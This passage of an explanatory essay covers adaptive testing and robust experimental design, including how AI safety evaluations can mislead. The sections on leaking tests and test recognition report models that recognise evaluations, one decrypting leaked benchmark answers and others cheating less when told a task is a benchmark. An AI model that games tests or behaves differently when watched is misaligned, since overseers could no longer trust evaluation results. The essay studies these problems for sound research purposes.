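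Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a failure probability of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so a tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm's magnitude by a third. If the pattern continues, the probability is 4.6% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. This is useful for planning, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a decision about release. The method assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because a language model had generated both sets. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real users may adapt their queries to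 the system. Queries from an adaptive search would also break the assumption, since the riskiest of 1,000 selected queries doesn't show how risky the worst of 1,000 ordinary queries would be.

### Benchmarks that choose their own questions

Some AI benchmarks now work like adaptive exams for AI systems. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?*, an October 2026 survey, these benchmarks convert their final estimate of the system's ability into a score or a ranking. Examples include *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) and, for medical questions, *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

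The aim is to save money, because large benchmarks are expensive to run on large models. According to the survey, the selected questions may no longer represent the full benchmark, so scoring requires a suitable correction and sometimes well-calibrated data from earlier models. Systems also receive different questions, which makes them harder to compare.

Safety tests fit the approach less well than knowledge tests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies it to several safety benchmarks, both adaptively and with one fixed subset for all systems. Before choosing the subset, it discards prompts on which the earlier models' results hardly differed. That is sensible for ranking those models, but a prompt they all handled safely may be the first one a new model fails.

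Choosing the most informative prompts also steers testing away from rare failures, which may be the ones that matter most. In the two-parameter model, a prompt on which a system fails half the time carries about 25 times as much information as an equally discriminating prompt on which it fails 1% of the time. A single ability scale also assumes that a system that is safer about violence tends to be safer about fraud. It can't describe a system whose developer trained it heavily against one and neglected the other.

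### Tests that leak

Test material can enter an AI system's training data, much as an examinee can see exam questions in advance. This can happen in red-teaming because developers train systems on the failures that testers find. Suppose the developer of the chatbot above trains it on the 180 inputs that produced failures. If it learns to handle those exact inputs but not similar ones, repeating the same tests will find almost no failures, while the failure rate in use stays near 0.3%.

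A system can also come across the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) discusses BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Answers had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and code repositories that a model could find while searching during the test. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. BrowseComp isn't a safety test, but counting those answers in the score would have overstated the model's ability to search.

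### Systems that recognize a test

Current AI systems often recognize when they are being tested, and they may behave differently when they do. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Monitoring systems in use may not make up for unreliable tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release testing that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Unreliable tests matter because, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all base release decisions partly on evaluation results.

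Suppose a system fails 5% of the time when it believes the situation is real and 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in every evaluation but in only 5% of real use, the measured failure rate is 1%, while the rate in real use is 4.8%. Weighting by selection probability doesn't fix this, because it corrects only for which inputs the tester tried, and the error comes from how the system behaved on them.

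Tests can also make a system look less safe than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied AI agents that meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. A failure found in a test may therefore come from a misunderstanding that would not arise in real use.

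A small experiment from the same month fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that invited cheating, with or without a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. With the line, cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. A model could learn from the line that it was being tested and also guess what the test measured, so that guess may explain the drop. The experiment covered one task over a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

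Realistic inputs make it harder for a model to recognize a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, the model labeled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated conversations that began with real users' messages, and almost all of the material from traditional tests. An adaptive search may lose this advantage even if it starts from real conversations, because each revision can take the input further from anything a user would write.

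## Which safeguards help, and what do they cost?

The cheapest safeguard is to check whether the answers fit the model, but adaptive selection weakens this check. A common person-fit statistic for exams averages how surprising each answer is:

z² = (Y − P)² / [P · (1 − P)]

Each question contributes (Y − P)² / (P(1 − P)) to the fit score, where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the predicted chance of a correct answer. When P = 0.9, a correct answer contributes 0.11 and a wrong one contributes 9, so a few misses on easy questions stand out. When P = 0.5, either answer contributes exactly 1. If an exam always selects questions with P = 0.5, everyone therefore gets the same fit score, including someone who answers by tossing a coin.

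### Looking for misfit

Bergstrom (1990) points out in *Computer-Adaptive Testing* that, in an adaptive exam, one can still compare the share of questions the examinee got right with the share expected under the model. The expected share follows from the average gap between the ability estimate at each step and the difficulty of the question asked at that step. For example, if the questions were 0.4 units too easy on average, the expected share is 60%. When the expected share is near 50% but the observed share is not, the examinee has behaved inconsistently.

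This comparison detects only large departures in one direction. In an exam of 40 questions, chance alone can move the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points either way, so an examinee needs at least 27 correct answers to stand out. Someone who misses two questions out of nerves, recovers with fifteen correct answers in a row and then gets half of the rest right will have 26 or 27, and so may not stand out. The coin tosser also goes undetected, because they get about half of the questions right.

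To catch the coin tosser, the exam has to include questions that an attentive person would almost certainly get right. If ten of the forty questions have P = 0.9 and the exam flags anyone who misses at least four of them, it will flag 83% of coin tossers and 1.3% of people who fit the model. With discrimination 1, each easy question provides 0.09 units of information instead of 0.25, so the whole exam collects 16% less information and its standard error rises by 9%.

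Perception researchers use *catch trials*, very easy trials that reveal lapses, for the same purpose. *Psychophysical measurements in children* (Witton, Talcott and Henning, 2017) reports that 350 schoolchildren aged 7 to 12 got 19% of such trials wrong, whereas lapse rates in trained adults rarely approach 5%. If children guess at random between two answers when they lapse, a 19% error rate implies lapses on 38% of trials. Witton and colleagues warn against comparing the thresholds of people who may differ this much in attention.

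Twenty catch trials are enough to spot an inattentive child. An observer who errs on 19% of easy trials has only a 1.5% chance of making no errors in all twenty. But that chance is 36% for an observer who errs on 5% and 67% for one who errs on 2%, so it is hard to tell those two apart with twenty trials. That is one reason to use a method like psi-marginal to determine when an easy trial is worth running.

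When the model predicts a 50% chance of each answer to a question, repeating the question can reveal errors that a single answer cannot. If the model is right, two independent answers should disagree half the time. If people contradict themselves on only 18% of such repeats, they favor one answer by about nine to one, and the model is wrong to predict a near-tie. People may also give the same answer because they remember their first one, so the repeats should be far apart. Repetition can't reveal errors where no questions are asked, such as in the middle of a curve when all the questions are at its ends.

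#### Questions that are unfair to one group

A group-bias test checks whether people of equal ability but from different groups do equally well on a question. It might reveal that a wordy mathematics problem is harder for people still learning the language. On a fixed test, the analyst can match people by their total score. In an adaptive exam, most people get about half the questions right, so the total score is a poor measure of ability. Kaptur, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Dependencies in Item-Adaptive CAT Data and Differential Item Functioning Detection*, review several attempts to adapt the standard bias tests for these exams and find that they performed poorly, in some cases raising too many false alarms.

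Kaptur and colleagues suspect the problem lies in matching people only by their final ability estimate. Two people can finish with the same estimate even if one reached the question after a run of mistakes and the other after a run of successes. Their model instead clusters the answers by the estimate the exam had just before it asked the question. It lets the success rate and the gap between the groups of people vary from cluster to cluster, then tests the average gap. In their simulations, this method gave fewer false alarms and found more of the biased questions than the alternatives did, especially in longer exams and for heavily used questions. But fitting the model can fail when it becomes too complex for the data.

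Group-bias tests work poorly on questions that the exam rarely asks. If a question has 114 answers, split evenly between two groups that get it right about half the time, the gap between the groups must be about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant. With 3,200 answers, a gap of 3.5 points is enough. These tests also require data on who belongs to which group, and they can't detect a bias that affects every question equally, because it shows up as a difference in estimated ability.

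#### A held-out random set

The most direct check is to draw some questions at random from the target distribution and keep their answers out of fitting and selection. The prediction error on these held-out questions estimates the error in actual use, and nobody has to guess beforehand what might be wrong with the model.

The number of held-out answers needed to detect an error depends on the error's size relative to the noise. In the chatbot example, a reward model trained only on close pairs predicted that 5% of raters would choose the more accurate answer when the accuracy gap was wide, but the true figure was 82%. Ten random pairs with wide gaps would reveal that error. In the rating example, the line fitted to the two ends is too high by 1/6 on average. With a noise standard deviation of 1, this difference reaches two standard errors only after about 144 held-out answers, far more than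 most sessions contain. Researchers can pool held-out answers from many people, but this reveals only errors those people share.

### Mixing in random questions

Random questions can do more if the procedure also learns from them. Suppose a share e of the ratings comes from stimuli spread evenly over the range from 0 to 1, and the rest comes from the two ends. Both sets are symmetric around the middle, so the fitted slope stays at 1 and only the height of the line changes. The intercept is −e/6, compared with −1/6 for the best-fitting line, so the line is too high by (1 − e)/6. With unlimited answers, the mean squared error is

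1/180 + (1 − e)² / 36

The first term is the error of the best possible line, and the second is the extra error caused by unrepresentative questions. The variance of the estimated slope is 1/(1 − 2e/3) times the variance under the endpoint design. The last two columns of the table include noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Share of random questions | Long-run error, relative to the best line | Slope variance, relative to endpoints only | Error after 24 answers | Error after 240 answers |
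|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 times | 1 | 0.089 | 0.039 |
| 20% | 4.2 times | 1.15 | 0.081 | 0.029 |
| 50% | 2.25 times | 1.5 | 0.075 | 0.019 |
| 100% | 1 | 3 | 0.089 | 0.014 |

The first random questions help most. Making 20% of the questions random removes 36% of the excess error and raises the slope variance by 15%. Going from 80% to 100% would remove only the last 4% of the excess error, while raising the slope variance from 2.1 to 3 times its minimum. At 24 answers, where the two pure designs tie, both mixtures do better than either pure design.

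Random questions also expose the curvature. Box and Draper's measure of how clearly a design would show it is 0 for the endpoint design and 4/45 for both a fully random design and one with 20% random questions. The 20% design matches the fully random one because its endpoint answers fix the line from which the middle departs. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the curvature reaches two standard errors after about 720 answers in both the 20% and fully random designs. A random share of 60% is best for detecting the curvature, which then reaches that level after 400 answers. Once the researcher sees the curvature, they can fit a quadratic and remove the remaining bias.

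Since every stimulus strength now has some chance of selection, the researcher could also weight the answers by selection probability. In this example, the weights would be 5 for the random answers and 0 for those at the ends, so the correction would discard 80% of the data.

If the true curve were straight, the random questions would only add variance. The increase is modest, at least when only a small share of the questions are random. Exam designers who add randomness to limit how often each question is used get some of the same protection against a wrong model.

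### Building representativeness into the rule

A random share ignores which of the representative questions are informative. Tang and colleagues instead designed a selection rule that considers both properties, and they began by splitting the error into parts. Let f* be the true curve, f̄ the best-fitting version of the model for the target distribution, and f̂ the version fitted to the answers so far. Averaging over the target distribution,

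error of f̂ = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2 · E[(f̄ − f*) · (f̂ − f̄)]

The first term comes from misspecification, and no choice of questions can reduce it. The second term is the estimation error, the distance between the current fit and the best one. In the rating example with endpoint questions, the two terms are 1/180 and 5/180.

The cross term depends on whether the two errors add up or cancel. If the best version of the model is 1 too high at some question and the current fit is 1 lower than that, the current fit is right at that question. Tang and colleagues call a positive cross term error amplification and a negative one de-amplification. For a straight-line model the term is always zero, because the best line leaves no error that another line could reduce.

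Tang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error. It includes a factor found by dividing each question's share of the target by its share of the data and taking the largest result. Asking only at the two ends makes this factor infinite, while choosing 20% of questions at random keeps it at 5. The bound can be very loose. In the rating example, with 20% random questions and unlimited answers, it is about 0.32, while the real error is 0.023. They list the bound's tightness as an open question.

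#### The selection rule

Their full rule, called R-IDeA, scores each candidate question as a product of three factors:

score(q) = EIG(q) · [1 − λ · D(past and q) / D(past)] · S(|f̂(q) − g(q)| − τ)

D measures the distance between the questions asked and the target distribution, so the second factor favors questions that make the set more representative. S is an S-shaped function rising from 0 to 1. The best fit f̄ is unknown, so the rule replaces it with g, a second curve trained to match the answers so far while differing from f̂ by at least τ. The user sets λ and τ. A simpler rule, R-I, omits the third factor.

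The argument for the third factor has a gap, because two predictions can be far apart and still err in opposite directions. Tang and colleagues state that when f̂ and f̄ are far enough apart, they must err in the same direction, so an answer to that question would help correct the fit. But if the true value is 0, the best model predicts 1 and the current fit predicts −10, the predictions are 11 apart and their errors have opposite signs. In effect, the factor favors questions on which two plausible curves disagree, which may well be useful, but the theorem does not show why.

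#### How it performed

Tang and colleagues tested the rules in three simulated tasks. In the first, the truth was y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x² plus noise, with x between −4 and 4, and they repeated the experiment 20 times.

| Task | What the model got wrong | Questions | A setting that did worse than random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a curve | Used a straight line for a quadratic | 10 | λ = 0.25, after they added a cubic term to the truth |
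| Locating two signal sources | Source strength and background level | 30 | λ = 1 |
| Timing blood samples after a drug dose | Assumed two absorption routes instead of one | 10 | λ = 0.25 |

With well-chosen settings, R-IDeA had the lowest error in all three tasks. In the curve task, ordinary information-based selection did worse than random questions when the model was wrong and about as well when the model was right. R-IDeA's advantage over random questions shrank slightly when the added cubic term made the model more wrong.

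The reason for R-IDeA's success is not entirely clear. In the source and blood-sampling tasks, its questions were less representative than any other method's, so representativeness can't be the whole explanation. Tang and colleagues attribute the success to de-amplification, but in the curve task the model is a straight line and the cross term is zero, so the improvement there must come from bringing the fitted line closer to the best one.

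A more practical problem is choosing the settings. λ = 1 worked well for blood samples but did worse than random questions for signal sources. Tang and colleagues found no simple direction in which to adjust λ or τ, and they leave automatic tuning to future work. A user who doesn't know the truth would need held-out answers to choose the settings, and could have used those answers for a share of randomly chosen questions instead.

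*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* later tested the recommended settings on different faults. In a blood-sampling task where half the answers were liable to be outliers, R-IDeA had a smaller typical error than the standard method, 1.53 against 1.92, but its predictions were far too confident, with an average log loss of 114 against 4.4. In a linear regression with outliers, its typical error was larger than the standard method's, 3.16 against 2.70. Tang and colleagues designed R-IDeA for curves of the wrong shape, and it keeps ordinary Bayesian updating, so it cannot discount outliers.

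### Giving the model more freedom

Another remedy for a curve of the wrong shape is to add flexible components, such as Gaussian processes, to the respondent model. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 workshop paper by Forster, Ivanova and Rainforth as an example of this approach. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over smooth curves. The model might then be a line plus an unknown smooth deviation, y = a + bx + δ(x).

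The deviation δ changes which questions look informative. Without δ, the uncertainty about the average rating is always lower at the midpoint than at the ends, so the procedure never asks at the midpoint. Suppose δ has a standard deviation of 0.25 and stays similar over distances of about half the range. Answers at the ends then cannot reduce the uncertainty at the midpoint below about 0.15. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the midpoint becomes more informative than the ends after about 45 answers, so the procedure asks there and detects the curve.

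Flexible models can do worse than the standard method in short sessions because they use answers to rule out deviations that may not exist, just as estimating the slope took too many trials in short perception sessions. They also suit prediction better than measurement, because when the aim is to learn the slope b, the deviation can imitate part of a slope and the data may not be enough to separate the two. A smooth deviation in x also can't supply an attribute that nobody recorded or make dependent answers independent.

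A simple precaution is to let the procedure choose only among questions like those on which somebody has checked the model. Saravanan, Knowles and colleagues (2026), in *DIFFBED*, found that when each question has many adjustable features, it is hard to write a respondent model that stays accurate for all of them. The search for the most informative question then exploits the model's errors. They compare this to reward hacking.

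### Trusting each answer less

*Tempering* raises the probability of each answer to a power ω between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. With ω = 0.5, a "yes" to question A multiplies the odds of type H by 3 instead of 9. For the coin tosser, the share of 25-answer sessions that end with odds of at least 729 to 1 falls from 69% to 23%. But reaching the same odds for a person who really is an L or an H then takes twice as many answers. Like assuming more noise, tempering leaves the best-fitting parameter unchanged, so it reduces false certainty but does not remove bias.

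Generalized Bayesian updating goes further and replaces the log-probability of an answer with another measure of how badly the answer fits. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* mostly uses a measure that discounts outliers. An answer three tolerances away from the prediction counts roughly a tenth as much as one that matches it. Discounting outliers can shift the estimate as well as widen its uncertainty. The paper also derives a matching version of expected information gain, so the procedure discounts outliers both when it chooses questions and when it learns from the answers. The outlier measure requires continuous answers, such as ratings, so yes-or-no questions need tempering or another measure.

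Discounting surprising answers is dangerous when the procedure starts from a wrong estimate, because the correct answers are then the surprising ones. The paper tested this with linear regressions whose true coefficients lay far from the prior. When the method tightened its tolerance quickly, its typical final error was 6.95, compared with 1.74 for standard updating, even though the model was right and there were no outliers. Tightening the tolerance slowly reduced the error to 1.60.

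One test concerned preferences. Simulated people each answered ten questions by using a slider to show which of two baskets of three goods they preferred. The table shows the typical prediction error over 50 runs, with standard errors between 0.01 and 0.03.

| Choice of questions | Updating | Correct model | 40% of answers liable to be outliers | Wrong noise level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard information gain | Standard | 0.144 | 0.205 | 0.346 |
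| Standard information gain | Tempered | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.354 |
| Random | Tempered | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.354 |
| Generalized information gain | Tempered | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.322 |

The new method clearly beat the standard one when there were outliers. But random questions with tempered updating did about as well, and tempering helped much less when standard information gain still chose the questions. The paper doesn't report random questions with standard updating for this task, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would come from random questions alone.

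The new methods did worse than the standard one in several other tests. In a test that used a correct model to choose five blood-sampling times, the typical error was 1.40 for standard updating and 2.64 for the main outlier-resistant version. With outliers, the errors were 1.92 and 3.03. This measure also penalizes wide predictions. On a measure that compares the whole predicted distribution with the true one, the outlier-resistant version did better with outliers (0.37 against 0.52) but worse without them. In a task about locating two objects, standard updating also did better when the model's only error was a noise level set somewhat too low.

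The user must choose ω before any data exist, and the paper offers no general method for choosing it. The values in its four tasks were 1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, depending partly on how good the prior was and how severe the faults were. The new method also takes longer to run. In the preference task it took about 8,000 seconds for ten questions, compared with about 7,400 for the standard method. Random questions with tempered updating took about 4,800, so choosing the questions accounted for roughly 40% of the new method's time. All three are too slow for a live interview. The tests covered only outliers and wrong noise, so they provide no evidence about missing attributes or curves of the wrong shape.

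Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree also use generalized updating, in *Gibbs Optimal Design of Experiments*. According to *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, their method predicts future answers with a separate, more flexible description of the respondent and does not address outliers. The separate description addresses the double reliance on one model, because a narrow model is no longer used to predict its own success. But somebody has to supply the second description, and if it is also wrong, it can misdirect the questions too.

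### Planning for the worst case

A robust selection rule doesn't assume that the model is right, only that the truth lies within some distance of it. Abdulsamad and colleagues describe this as a game. The experimenter picks a way of choosing questions, and an adversary then picks the true process, anywhere within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model, so as to make the answers as uninformative as possible. The experimenter's best response turns out to involve tempering, with a power α that falls as the allowed distance grows. When α is close to 1, the rule's score for a question is approximately

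EIG − ((1 − α)/2) · Var(information gained)

The rule therefore avoids questions whose value depends heavily on which answer comes back.

They tested it in 10,000 simulated experiments on each of two problems. One was a linear regression in which the true noise produced more extreme values than the model assumed. The standard method had a typical error of 0.257, and the most cautious version reduced this only to 0.247. Choosing questions at random, with the same cautious updating, gave a typical error of 0.462. The true relationship was a line, so asking at the ends of the range was still the right choice.

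The second problem was an A/B test, which assigns people to one of two versions of a product and compares the success rates. These rates varied more than the model allowed, and caution reduced the typical error from 0.106 to 0.071. Most of the gain came from the updating, since random assignment with moderate tempering had an error of 0.090, lower than the standard method with its optimal assignment. In both problems, the standard method's uncertainty ranges contained the truth far less often than their stated level, and tempering reduced the shortfall.

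In the A/B test, the standard rule assigned 41 of 100 people to version A, but the more cautious robust rule assigned nobody to it when α was about 0.15 or less. The average error still fell because the simulation drew the true success rates from the prior, which made the prior's estimate for version A reasonable. An experimenter with a poor prior would have no data on version A to correct it. Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst case can be too conservative, and they treat α as a subjective choice made before seeing any data.

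Other robust rules protect against narrower faults. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* considers only priors close to the original one, so it helps when the prior is slightly wrong, which further answers would usually correct anyway. *Robust Sequential Experimental Design for A/B Testing* limits the worst-case error of one estimate, the difference between the versions. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* aims for decisions that remain sound when conditions change. In its experiments, conventional selection quickly reached confident but fragile decisions, while the robust rule's decisions were more stable.

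A measure of information can rank questions badly even if it allows for a wrong model. *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* shows that, when the model is wrong, the experiments ranked most informative can increase bias and lead to confident errors. Expected generalized information gain, which researchers proposed for this situation, also breaks the rules that a sensible ranking of experiments should obey.
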